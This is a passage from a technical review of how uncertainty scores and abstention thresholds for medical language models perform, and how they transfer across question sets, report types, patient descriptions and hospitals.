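Most of the improvement comes from declining hard kinds of question. On the public collection, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 59% to 79%. If it had answered the same number of questions of each of the four kinds, but chosen at random, its accuracy would still have reached 73%. Only about six points came from telling right answers from wrong ones within a kind. Radiologists rarely need help identifying the organ in an image, and a department might ask only about abnormalities. GPT-4.1 answered a quarter of those questions, and 28 of its 31 answers were wrong.

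The threshold is also less strict than it sounds. Wienholt and colleagues suggest 0.3 for diagnostic support, a quarter of the maximum entropy. They use base-10 logarithms, so 15 answers that split nine to six between two diagnoses have an entropy of 0.29, and the system would still answer. A published threshold is equally strict only in software that uses the same logarithm base. With natural logarithms, a threshold of 0.3 would accept only unanimous samples and splits of 14 to one.

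The paper estimates that the method costs $0.72 per question with GPT-4o, including $0.61 for the entailment checks, and takes about six seconds if the calls run in parallel. Both thresholds were fixed fractions of the maximum and had no certified error rate. The paper recommends setting the thresholds separately for each model.

### Checking whole reports

A chest X-ray report contains many statements, so researchers adapted SelfCheckGPT's sentence-by-sentence approach to these reports. The two main examples date from late 2024 and used report-writing models that are no longer current, but how they set thresholds and the kinds of error they missed are still instructive.

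In *RadFlag*, Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024) generated one report at a low temperature and ten more at a higher one, then had GPT-4 count how many of the ten supported each sentence of the first. A sampled report counts as supporting a normal finding, such as "the lungs are clear", unless it contradicts the finding, because reports often leave normal findings out. It counts as supporting an abnormal finding only if it mentions the finding, because reports normally list every abnormality. These rules resolve much of the confusion between omission and disagreement in SelfCheckGPT. A report that gives a different severity, such as "mild" instead of "moderate" enlargement of the heart, still counts as support, so the method will miss errors in severity.

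The researchers chose the thresholds by applying conformal risk control to 300 labelled reports. This method, a relative of conformal prediction, limits an average error rate, and they set the limit on false alarms at 5%. The system flagged sentences supported by fewer than six of the ten samples for the model MedVersa, and by fewer than four for the model RaDialog.

On 208 further reports, 73% of the sentences flagged for MedVersa were unsupported by the radiologist's report, and these made up 28% of all its unsupported sentences. For RaDialog, the figures were 71% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues fairly describe this as high precision, but the sentences that were not flagged matter more to a reader. Removing the flagged sentences lowered the unsupported share from 37% to 31% for MedVersa and from 48% to 43% for RaDialog.

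The guarantee is also weaker than the paper's informal description, which presents it as a limit on false alarms as a share of true sentences. The calculation uses their share of all sentences, true and false. False alarms stayed under 5% by that measure, but they were 6% of true sentences for MedVersa and 9% for RaDialog.

The method can also reject a whole report. With a cut-off of two flagged sentences, it rejected 57 of MedVersa's 208 reports and accepted the other 151. The rejected reports had an average of 4.2 unsupported statements. The accepted ones had an average of 1.9, which is still too many to sign a report without reading it. GPT-4 judged which statements were unsupported, and it agreed with clinicians on 84% of 547 sentences.

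Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, scored whole reports directly. They compared the report r with each of T = 10 sampled reports r_t, using GREEN, a measure of factual agreement between two radiology reports:

U(r) = (1/T) Σ_t (1 − GREEN(r, r_t))

To score single sentences, software extracted each body part or observation and labeled the observations as present, absent or uncertain. A sentence's uncertainty was the share of its items missing from a sampled report, averaged over the ten samples. The software needs one pass per report, instead of a call to a large model for every sentence.

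The researchers withheld the most uncertain 20% of reports instead of setting a fixed cut-off on the uncertainty score. The average GREEN score of the remaining reports rose by 10% for RaDialog and 9.2% for a second model. Withholding a fixed percentage keeps the answer rate the same at every hospital but does not limit the error rate. If a second hospital's scans were twice as hard, the system would still release 80% of the reports.

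GREEN was also used both to compute the uncertainty and to measure report quality, which favours the method. For RaDialog, the correlation between GREEN-based uncertainty and report quality was −0.53 when quality was measured with GREEN, compared with −0.39 for uncertainty based on simple word similarity. When quality was measured with RadCliQ, the two correlations were much closer, at −0.41 and −0.37.

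In RaDialog reports, the most uncertain sentence was also the least accurate 82.9% of the time, but the least uncertain sentence was the most accurate only 59.1% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to wrong sentences that had low uncertainty scores. A radiologist could use such scores to decide which sentences to check first, but a low score would not justify skipping a sentence.

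Both methods did badly on findings about the lining of the lungs. *RadFlag* caught 54 of MedVersa's 141 unsupported sentences about tubes, wires and other devices, but only 9 of 72 about the lining, a category that includes fluid and collapsed lungs. In Wang and colleagues' results, the correlation between uncertainty and quality was close to zero (−0.08) for reports on collapsed lungs. They attribute this to the shortage of positive cases in the training data, only about 1%. A collapsed lung can be an emergency, and a hospital that sees many of them, such as a trauma centre, would be relying on the uncertainty score where it works worst. Neither method detects findings that the report leaves out.

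### Letting the model decide to abstain

Two benchmarks from 2026 suggest that models seldom select an "I don't know" option, although offering one would be a simpler approach.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, added an abstention option to multiple-choice medical questions and, in one version, removed a detail needed for the answer. Human reviewers checked a sample of the altered questions and judged abstaining right in 77.55% of cases. The model abstained in only 13.16% of those cases. When it did abstain, the reviewers agreed 71.43% of the time.

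The smallest numbers that fit these percentages are 49 questions, of which 38 called for abstention, and seven abstentions, of which five were justified. On these questions, 78% of random abstentions would have been justified, so the sample is no evidence that the model chose the right questions to abstain on, although Machcha and colleagues conclude that it rarely abstains without need. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement, and switching on the reasoning mode of Qwen models made them abstain slightly less often.

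In a harsher test, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, 2026) removed the correct option, leaving only wrong answers, and described abstaining as a safety decision with clinical consequences. Leading models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question.

These results favour an external threshold, since a hospital can tighten it without needing the model to change its behaviour. They don't show that sampling would have caught the same cases, because a model that isn't given the question might still pick the same option in every sample.

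### What examination questions leave out

Medical exam questions include all the relevant facts and few irrelevant ones. A doctor's question about a real patient may omit the patient's kidney function or other drugs, and a good reply would ask for them. The altered questions in Machcha and colleagues' benchmark are closer to a doctor's questions, but they are still multiple choice.

Marking against a key also misses harm that the key doesn't cover. *WHBench* (2026) had 22 models write full responses on women's health topics and counted those that contained unsafe advice or left out something needed for safety. The share ranged from 12.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most models recognised urgent cases, with pass rates of 89% to 100%, but pass rates for awareness of reasons not to give a treatment ranged from 18% to 94%. Models did worst on patients' circumstances, such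 as insurance and access to care, where none passed more than 19.1% of the time. A short answer that names the right drug would be marked correct even though it addresses none of these points.

*WHBench* covers the same field as the study by Penny-Dimri and colleagues. It doesn't test semantic entropy, but it shows that an AUROC for short answers can establish little about advice. If every sample recommends the drug in the answer key and none mentions that the patient shouldn't take it, the samples agree, the answer counts as correct, and the AUROC improves.

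Exam questions also don't vary the patient, so they can't show whether a score changes when the same case describes someone of another race or sex. And because all candidates are marked against one answer key, the questions can't reflect differences between hospitals' drug lists.

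## Experiments that move a threshold to new data or new patient descriptions

Some experiments set a threshold on one collection of questions or documents and apply it to another. One experiment changes only one sentence about the patient in the case description.

A threshold is easiest to move between two samples of the same collection. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, tested this case with two models on two sets of mathematics problems. They measured uncertainty with a small probe rather than by comparing sampled answers. The probe reads the model's hidden state at every token and estimates the chance that the final answer will be right, and the system stops writing when that estimate drops below a threshold. To abstain on 30% of questions, for example, they chose the threshold that would have stopped 30% of the answers in a held-out set. On new questions,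 the abstention rate differed from its target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

It is much easier to meet a target abstention rate than a target error rate, because the abstention rate depends only on the distribution of scores, not on which answers are right. When Phi-3-mini withheld 90% of its answers, 99% of the remaining answers were right on school problems but only 64% were right on olympiad problems. Similarly, two hospitals could both abstain as often as planned but have error rates of 1% and 36% among the questions they answered.

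Davidov and colleagues also trained the probe on one set of problems and tested it on the other. It did almost as well as a probe trained on the same set it was tested on, though the gap was slightly larger when the training problems were from olympiads and the test problems were from school. But they compared accuracy at each abstention rate, which mainly tests whether the probe still ranks answers well on new problems. For a fixed threshold to carry over, the scores must also keep the same numerical scale.

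### Between trivia and arithmetic

Bakman and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini answer questions from TriviaQA (trivia), Natural Questions (real Google searches) and GSM8K (school arithmetic). For each of 19 uncertainty scores, they set thresholds on 500 labelled questions from one collection and applied them to 1,000 test questions, repeating the procedure with five random seeds. The scores that compare sampled answers used five answers per question. Three of the 19 scores need a model's internal numbers, so GPT-4o-mini has results for only 16.

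Their measure starts from recall, which here means the share of wrong answers that the threshold catches. For each target recall r*, they find the threshold that achieves it on the calibration set and record the recall r that the same threshold achieves on the test set. The average recall error is

ARE = (1/|R|) Σ |r* − r|

where R is the list of targets from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. If thresholds meant to catch 70%, 80% and 90% of errors actually catch 55%, 72% and 88%, the gaps are 15, 8 and 2 points, and their average is 0.083. The worst possible value is 0.5, for thresholds that catch every error, or none, whatever the target.

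The table gives the average recall error on TriviaQA for ten of the scores. The column headings name the questions used to set the threshold.

| Score | Llama, trivia | Llama, searches | Llama, arithmetic | GPT-4o-mini, trivia | GPT-4o-mini, searches | GPT-4o-mini, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
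| MARS | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.040 |
| Average token probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| Degree matrix | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.142 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.173 | 0.076 | 0.056 | 0.115 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.142 |
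| LARS | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.289 |
| INSIDE | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 | – | – | – |

MARS averages token probabilities, giving more weight to the words that answer the question. LARS is a small trained model that takes the question, the answer and the token probabilities as input. INSIDE compares the hidden states of several samples. The degree-matrix score is the simplest of the similarity-graph scores from Lin and colleagues.

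For Llama, thresholds set on one sample of trivia questions work well on another for nearly every score. Thresholds set on arithmetic questions do worse. Semantic entropy's error roughly doubles, from 0.035 to 0.073, while the degree-matrix score's error roughly quadruples, from 0.041 to 0.169. With an error of 0.169, a threshold meant to catch 80% of wrong answers might catch 63% or 97%. The error measure doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, although the difference would matter a great deal to a hospital.

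Four scores keep their error below 0.10 throughout the results: MARS, semantic entropy, eccentricity, and a version of eccentricity that scores a particular answer instead of the question. Bakman and colleagues write that only the first three have a consistently low error and that all the others exceed 0.10 somewhere, but the fourth score's highest error is 0.098.

GPT-4o-mini is an exception to the pattern, because its semantic entropy thresholds had a larger error when they came from the matching trivia data (0.060) than when they came from arithmetic (0.045). The most likely explanation is noise. A threshold for recall depends only on the scores of wrong answers, which a good model rarely gives. If 50 of the 500 calibration answers and 100 of the 1,000 test answers were wrong, chance alone would produce an average recall error of about 0.05. With 150 and 300 wrong answers, it would produce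 about 0.03, which is close to the error of Llama's better scores. Both models' errors on matching data are therefore probably close to the lowest that 500 calibration questions allow.

The exception also does not hold in the opposite direction. When Bakman and colleagues tested on arithmetic, GPT-4o-mini's semantic entropy had an error of 0.026 with a threshold from arithmetic and 0.063 with one from trivia. Llama's error rose from 0.020 to 0.068. Semantic entropy therefore had a higher error with the transferred threshold in three of the four comparisons between trivia and arithmetic, though never by much.

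LARS had the worst result, an error of 0.395 for GPT-4o-mini when thresholds moved from trivia to arithmetic. Its developers had trained it on 18,000 questions from all three collections, but this evidently didn't put trivia and arithmetic scores on a common scale.

The semantic entropy results may not apply to a hospital that gets only text from its model. Bakman and colleagues used Kuhn and colleagues' original formula, which needs token probabilities. Thresholds for the discrete version, which needs only text, might not transfer as well. Eccentricity also needs only text and did about as well as semantic entropy, so it is the safer choice for such a hospital, based on this experiment.

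Even with a perfect average recall error, selective risk would still rise with the model's error rate, as the formula for shifted risk showed.

Hospitals also differ in what they tell the model before the user types anything. Bakman and colleagues tested how changes to the prompt affect ranking, but not how they affect thresholds. Earlier conversation and one or two typing errors made little difference to most scores. An instruction to be confident and avoid hesitation did more harm, especially to GPT-4o-mini's scores based on token probabilities. Scores based on agreement between samples were harmed less. The researchers found the wording for GPT-4o-mini through an automated search for prompts that damage the scores, so an ordinary request for decisive answers would probably do less harm. Even so, a hospital that adds such a request is no longer using the model under the conditions in which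 the threshold was chosen.

### When one collection has far more errors

Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, moved thresholds between three question sets with very different error rates. Four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters answered 50 questions from each set. They got 93% wrong on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions.

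For each of six error-detection methods, Cherif chose the threshold with the best F1 score on one set and applied it to all three. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that the system flags. The table gives averages over the six methods. Its last row gives the F1 of a system that flags every answer, which was calculated from the error rates and isn't from the paper.

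| Threshold from | Tested on ARC-Challenge | Tested on Natural Questions | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None (flag every answer) | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Thresholds from the two hard sets do no better than flagging everything, except on the easy set, where they do very slightly better. Cherif attributes the pattern to the error rates, which seems right, and concludes that each domain needs its own threshold. But ARC-Challenge's own threshold reached only 0.19, and that figure depends on five wrong answers out of 200. The experiment contains too few good thresholds to show much about how a good threshold performs on new data.

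F1 can also make the more dangerous system look better. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 20% of right ones on both TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge. Its F1 is 0.88 on TruthfulQA and 0.17 on ARC-Challenge, but 77% of the answers it releases on TruthfulQA are wrong, compared with 0.6% on ARC-Challenge. Because the threshold catches and flags the same percentages on both datasets, this difference in selective risk comes entirely from the models' error rates.

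A separate problem in these tests was that wrong answers had slightly lower semantic entropy than right ones, because the small models tended to repeat the same misconception and to word correct answers in several ways. Even after Cherif reversed the score, its AUROC was only 0.527, so the usual rule of withholding high-entropy answers would have done slightly worse than chance. Models this small are a poor guide to current ones, but the TruthfulQA result shows that a threshold can fail in a new domain because the score no longer ranks wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones.

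Whether a threshold holds also depends on which dataset it moves from and which it moves to. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models on TriviaQA and on PopQA, whose questions range from famous subjects to obscure ones. The score was P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, so again no samples were compared. Moon used labelled answers to convert the score into a probability of being right, then let the system answer only when that probability exceeded 75%.

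With a conversion fitted on TriviaQA, the system answered 29% of PopQA's questions and scored lower than if it had always abstained. A right answer scored 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, so fewer than 75% of the answers it gave were right. The size of the loss suggests the share was nearer half. The threshold moved from PopQA to TriviaQA was cautious and caused no comparable loss. A hospital with easier questions is therefore a bad source for another hospital's threshold, while a threshold from one with harder questions may only reduce the number of questions the system answers.

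Writing the threshold into the prompt would avoid the conversion, but the number had little effect on how often Moon's models abstained. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 75%. With that line included, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one point, and in the wrong direction.

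### When the system finds fewer documents

Changing the software that looks up documents for a model can also change what a score means, even if the hospital's patients stay the same. In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) studied four models of roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters that answer from retrieved passages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They mostly studied perplexity, which is calculated from the token probabilities of one answer. Semantic entropy was weaker in six of the eight combinations of model and question set.

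In the main test, a model made one small unsupported change to an answer, such as a different date, and the researchers matched supported and unsupported answers for length. Perplexity separated the two well, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.91. The researchers then gave the models only the top-ranked passage and labelled the unsupported answers that the models produced without deliberate changes. The AUROC was 0.285 for Gemma 3 4B on one question set and 0.200 for Qwen2.5 14B on another. Below 0.5, unsupported answers mostly look safer than supported ones, so a threshold would tend to withhold the supported answers instead. With two passages, the AUROCs rose to about 0.75.

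When the passage lacks the decisive fact, a model can fill the gap with what it learned in training. Such text is easy for it to predict, so low perplexity then shows only that the answer is familiar. Suppose hospital B's search fails to find the local drug list. The model may still recommend nitrofurantoin from its training, with low perplexity, just as it would if it had read the list at hospital A.

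The two extreme figures are imprecise because each comes from 100 answers. Only seven of Qwen's were supported, which gives a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.40. Both intervals are below 0.5, though, so the reversal in these two cases is unlikely to be chance. However, an unsupported answer isn't always wrong.

### Between kinds of medical document

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) got the most encouraging results in *CARE*, where they moved thresholds between five collections of documents. Four are clinical: conversations between doctors and patients, records of hospital stays, radiology findings, and discharge notes from a private collection. The fifth contains biomedical articles.

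In their system, Llama 3.3 70B writes a summary, and a second model, GPT-5-mini, rates each sentence of the source five times for importance and five times for whether the summary covers it. The system averages the ratings and highlights sentences that look both important and missing, so that a clinician can check them. It doesn't withhold anything. The repeated ratings resemble sampled answers, but they all apply to a single summary.

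Two thresholds determine what the system highlights, one for importance and one for missing coverage. Bedi and colleagues chose them with the fixed-sequence version of Learn then Test. This certified with 95% confidence that the system would miss on average no more than 15% of a document's omissions. GPT-5 supplied the labels. The team then applied each pair of thresholds to the other four collections. The table gives the percentage of omissions missed, averaged over 100 random splits.

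| Thresholds from | Conversations | Hospital stays | Radiology | Discharge notes | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Hospital stays | 7.9 | 10.3 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Radiology | 10.4 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 11.1 |
| Discharge notes | 9.5 | 15.5 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| Articles | 8.3 | 11.6 | 0.4 | 7.1 | 7.4 |

In 19 of the 20 transfers, the system missed 15% or less. It missed 15.5% in the transfer from discharge notes to hospital stays. These two collections are the closest in purpose, since both lead to an account of a hospital admission, and moving between them is the closest the experiment comes to a change of hospital. The excess is tiny and the reverse transfer stayed within 15%, so this result deserves little weight, but the similarity of the documents did not prevent it.

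Learn then Test has to allow for an unlucky draw of calibration documents, so the threshold pairs it accepted were conservative on their own collections, where they missed only 2% to 10% of omissions. This safety margin gives clinicians more to read. The system highlighted 62% of the sentences in the hospital-stay records and 66% of those in the discharge notes, or about 236 sentences per document. The certified thresholds highlighted between 1.08 and 2.5 times as many sentences as thresholds chosen only to minimise work, which carry no guarantee. In a system that abstains, a similar margin would mean withholding more correct answers.

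Moving a threshold to new data can increase wasted effort. Thresholds set on conversations missed only 5.2% of the omissions in hospital-stay records, half as many as thresholds set on those records, presumably because they highlighted more of the text. The low miss rate alone would make the transfer look successful.

The 95% guarantee no longer applies once the threshold is moved, because it covers only the population from which the calibration documents came. The results describe five collections and give no probability that a sixth will stay within the limit. The 20 transfers reuse the same five collections, so they are far from 20 independent trials.

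In Bedi and colleagues' other test, the system flags unsupported sentences in the summary, with a limit of 15% on the share of documents in which it misses at least one. The method controls only the expected rate, so it leaves a smaller margin below the limit. On the private discharge notes, the system missed at least one such sentence in 12.7% of documents under a random split. When the researchers set the threshold on short documents from that collection and tested it on long ones, the rate rose to 17.5%. Longer documents offer more chances to miss a sentence, so a hospital whose notes are longer than its neighbour's could exceed the limit even if every sentence were equally easy to judge. The researchers didn't test whether these thresholds hold when moved from one collection to another.

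They did, however, keep the documents and thresholds fixed and change who labelled the omissions. On 15 conversations, the system missed 21.0% of the omissions labelled by one clinician, 6.7% of those labelled by the other, and 3.3% of those labelled by GPT-5. Fifteen conversations are too few to give precise rates, but the gap between the two clinicians is bigger than the effect of any transfer in the table. The clinicians disagreed about what a good summary must include, and hospitals can differ on that too.

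### Changing one sentence about the patient

Testoni and Calixto (2026), whose earlier work compared scores across medical specialties, made the smallest change in any of these experiments. In *Calibrated?*, they took 2,364 questions about adult patients from US licensing examinations and added one sentence to each case, such as "The patient identifies as homosexual" or "The patient is Catholic". Other versions described the patient as heterosexual, Muslim or atheist, or combined an orientation with a religion. They left out questions that already mentioned orientation or religion, and analysed psychiatry separately. In principle, the additions did not change the right answer.

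Nine models answered each version ten times at temperature 0.7, with the options reshuffled every time. Confidence was 1 minus the ratio of the chosen options' entropy to its maximum. The researchers measured calibration mainly with the Brier score, where lower is better. The table shows changes from the original question, in percentage points for accuracy and confidence and in relative terms for the Brier score.

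| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy change, heterosexual | Accuracy change, homosexual | Confidence change, homosexual | Brier score | Brier change, homosexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.6% | +0.7 | −0.3 | −1.3 | 0.24 | +4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.8% | −1.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 | 0.28 | +3% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama 8B | 64.2% | −1.6 | −2.4 | −1.8 | 0.21 | +14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% | −1.7 | −2.6 | −3.4 | 0.20 | +5% |
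| Qwen3 30B | 73.4% | −0.3 | −1.0 | −1.2 | 0.17 | +6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.3% | −1.7 | −2.9 | −2.6 | 0.08 | +29% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 77.4% | −2.7 | −7.2 | −5.5 | 0.10 | +32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.4% | −1.4 | −3.1 | −0.1 | 0.12 | +11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.3 | 0.07 | +6% |

Accuracy fell for all nine models when the patient was described as homosexual, and the fall was significant for seven. Part of the fall comes from adding any sentence, because accuracy also fell for eight models when the patient was described as heterosexual. The difference in accuracy between the two descriptions better measures the effect of orientation, and is about 4.6 points for OpenBioLLM and 0.5 to 1.9 points for the others.

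Testoni and Calixto describe a "calibration crisis", which is a strong phrase for some of these numbers. The largest relative increases in Brier score belong to models whose scores were very low to begin with. A 29% increase takes Llama 3.1 70B from 0.08 to about 0.10, which is still far better than Llama 3.2 3B's score on the unaltered questions. Combining orientation with religion often did more harm than either alone, as they conclude. For example, Bio-Medical-Llama's accuracy fell by 5.6 points for a homosexual Catholic patient. But the fall was larger than for "homosexual" on its own in only 15 of the 27 combinations that included it, and OpenBioLLM did better with a religion added than without.

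The effect of a fixed abstention threshold depends on changes in confidence as well as accuracy. OpenBioLLM's confidence fell along with its accuracy, so a fixed threshold would withhold more answers about these patients and catch some of the extra errors. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell by three points, but its confidence barely changed. With a fixed threshold, it would probably answer about as often as before but get more of those answers wrong, and its confidence scores would not reflect the increase in errors.

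Testoni and Calixto then removed the answer options and had three of the models answer in free text. GPT-5-mini converted the questions, grouped the sampled answers by meaning and graded them. People checked the converted questions and the groupings, and an intensive care doctor agreed with the grading 89% of the time.

| Model, free text | Accuracy | Accuracy change, heterosexual | Accuracy change, homosexual | Confidence change, homosexual | Brier score | Brier change, homosexual |
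|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.1% | −1.5 | −3.6 | −3.9 | 0.32 | −3.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 50.5% | +0.2 | −1.8 | −1.6 | 0.38 | +1.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 69.3% | −0.6 | −3.8 | −2.3 | 0.24 | +5.3% |

All three models became less accurate for homosexual patients, but calibration clearly worsened only for GPT-5.1. Llama's Brier score improved because its confidence fell at least as far as its accuracy. In one case, GPT-5.1 correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to cirrhosis. With the extra sentence, it attributed the failure to kidney disease caused by HIV, which nothing in the case supported, and its confidence stayed high. One example can't establish how common such confident errors are.

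This study did not apply a threshold, so the effect on selective risk has to be estimated. Suppose a threshold accepts 30% of GPT-5.1's wrong free-text answers and 90% of its right ones, regardless of patient group. A 3.8-point fall in accuracy would then raise selective risk from about 13% to 15%. That increase is small for a whole hospital, but it is unfair because it falls on one group of patients, and an average over all patients would hide most of it.

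The exact wording doesn't seem to matter much, since results were similar when the information was in the first line of the case or when "gay" replaced "homosexual". A harder objection is that a model might have a legitimate reason to shift some probability between diagnoses, because sexual orientation can be statistically linked to some conditions. Testoni and Calixto accept this, but it wouldn't justify a diagnosis for which the case contains no evidence.

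Removing the answer options had a far larger effect than adding the extra sentence. On the original questions, GPT-5.1 had 89% accuracy and 93% confidence with options, and 69% accuracy and 90% confidence without them. The question sets and the scaling of confidence may not match exactly across the two formats, but these differences are unlikely to explain why the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 3 points to 21. A hospital that set its threshold on multiple-choice questions and applied it to questions without options would face a bigger problem than any patient description caused here.

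### Method, margin or size of shift

These experiments disagree partly because they measure different things. Average recall error and CARE's miss rate for omissions both concern the share of errors that get through, so they barely depend on how many errors there are. Cherif's F1 scores and Moon's scoring rule do depend on how many there are. If a threshold catches the same share of wrong answers and withholds the same share of right ones as before, a move to harder questions raises F1 and lowers Moon's score.

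Recall error depends heavily on the choice of score, even when the shift is the same. For Llama, moving thresholds from arithmetic to trivia gave average recall errors from 0.069 for eccentricity to 0.295 for INSIDE. The error also depends on the size of the shift. The degree-matrix score had an error of 0.033 with thresholds from Google searches and 0.169 with thresholds from arithmetic. Two hospitals' questions are probably more alike than arithmetic and trivia, so results from that move may be too pessimistic. But the hospitals' questions are surely less alike than two random samples of one collection, and none of these experiments measures how much they differ.

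CARE succeeded mainly because its thresholds were strict enough to leave a margin below the 15% limit on missed omissions. Eight of the 20 transfers increased the share of omissions missed, by 0.5 to 5.2 points compared with the collection's own thresholds, but only one broke the limit. If every collection had started at exactly 15% and changed by as much as it did, all eight would have broken it.

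CARE could highlight more sentences until it missed very little, but a system that abstains based on sampled answers can't always get the same protection by tightening its threshold. With discrete semantic entropy, the strictest threshold accepts an answer only when all the samples agree. If the answers accepted at that setting already miss the target at hospital A, the threshold can't be tightened further for hospital B.

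## Evidence from patient records at several hospitals

No study appears to have set a threshold on sampled free-text answers at one hospital and tested it at another. Most of the evidence from several hospitals concerns models that predict a category or a risk, such as whether a patient will die. A smaller part concerns models that write text but give only one answer per question.

Wienholt and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They applied the same thresholds on discrete semantic entropy to two collections of medical images, a public archive of teaching cases and a set of routine clinical examinations. The table gives the results for the stricter threshold, 0.3.

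| Model | Images | Wrong before abstention | Answer rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Teaching cases | 41% | 61% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | Clinical examinations | 66% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | Teaching cases | 37% | 75% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | Clinical examinations | 66% | 61% | 55% |

Selective risk more than doubled for both models, and its odds rose about fourfold. The models' higher error rate multiplied the odds by 2.8 for GPT-4o and 3.3 for GPT-4.1. The score also separated right from wrong answers less well, which multiplied the odds by a further 1.4 and 1.2, respectively. A hospital would probably notice GPT-4o's answer rate falling from 61% to 14%, but GPT-4.1's smaller fall would be much harder to notice.

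This comparison falls well short of a test between two hospitals. Wienholt and colleagues did not choose the thresholds on either collection, and most of the teaching questions are of types easier than diagnosis. If we compare the clinical questions only with the teaching questions about abnormalities, GPT-4.1's selective risk falls from 90% to 55%. GPT-4o's clinical figure is also based on only 29 answers.

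### How errors at different hospitals cancel out

Pooling results from many hospitals can make a threshold look reliable even if it fails at each of them. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. The study used 106,488 records from 82 hospitals in eICU, a US database. It also compared six care units within one Boston hospital, using 58,879 patients from the MIMIC-IV database.

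Each model uses data recorded during the first day to estimate the risk of death. Conformal prediction turns that estimate into a set that contains "death", "survival", both or neither. The target is for 90% of the sets to contain the true outcome.

Hospitals differ in what they measure, and predictions may be harder to make for patients without a recorded measurement. You et al. therefore looked for the measurement whose recording varied most between hospitals, which was urine output or bicarbonate. They set one cut-off for patients who had the measurement and another for patients who didn't. They used separate groups of hospitals to train the models, choose the measurement, set the cut-offs and test them.

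The gap in the table is the distance, in percentage points, between actual set coverage and the 90% target for whichever of the two patient groups is further from the target. The last two columns show how much using two cut-offs instead of one reduces the gap.

| Model, eICU | Gap, one cut-off | Gap, two cut-offs | Reduction, hospitals pooled | Reduction, hospitals tested separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
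| Logistic regression | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.91 | 0.45 |
| Boosted trees | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.34 | −0.23 |
| Neural network | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.17 | 0.04 |

Most of the benefit disappears when each hospital is tested separately, and for boosted trees it becomes a small loss. The loss could easily be due to chance. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the three figures in the last column is clearly different from zero.

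The pooled figures can mislead, as a two-hospital example shows. Its percentages come from a constructed case in You et al. Suppose hospitals A and B each have 1,000 patients, and each records lactate for half of them. The table shows how many sets contain the true outcome.

| | Lactate recorded | Lactate not recorded | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 400 of 500 (80%) | 500 of 500 (100%) | 90% |
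| Hospital B | 500 of 500 (100%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 90% |
| Both hospitals | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 90% |

Both patient groups meet the target exactly when we pool the hospitals, and each hospital meets it when we pool its patients. But at each hospital one group falls ten points short, and pooling the hospitals hides this because the same group exceeds the target at the other hospital. The shortfalls appear only in a table that divides patients by both hospital and group.

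Pooled selective risk can also hide differences between hospitals. If a system answers 500 questions at each of hospitals A and B and gets 10 wrong at A and 90 wrong at B, its pooled selective risk is 10%. A supplier could truthfully report that the system meets a 10% target, even though 18% of its answers at B are wrong.

Pooling also gives more weight to hospitals where a group is common. Suppose 900 of A's 1,000 patients lack a measurement, compared with 100 of B's. If coverage for these patients is 90% at A and 70% at B, the pooled coverage is 88%, while the average of the two hospitals is 80%. According to You and colleagues, this kind of weighting caused the reversal for boosted trees. For the other two models, most of the benefit disappeared because errors at different hospitals no longer cancelled out.

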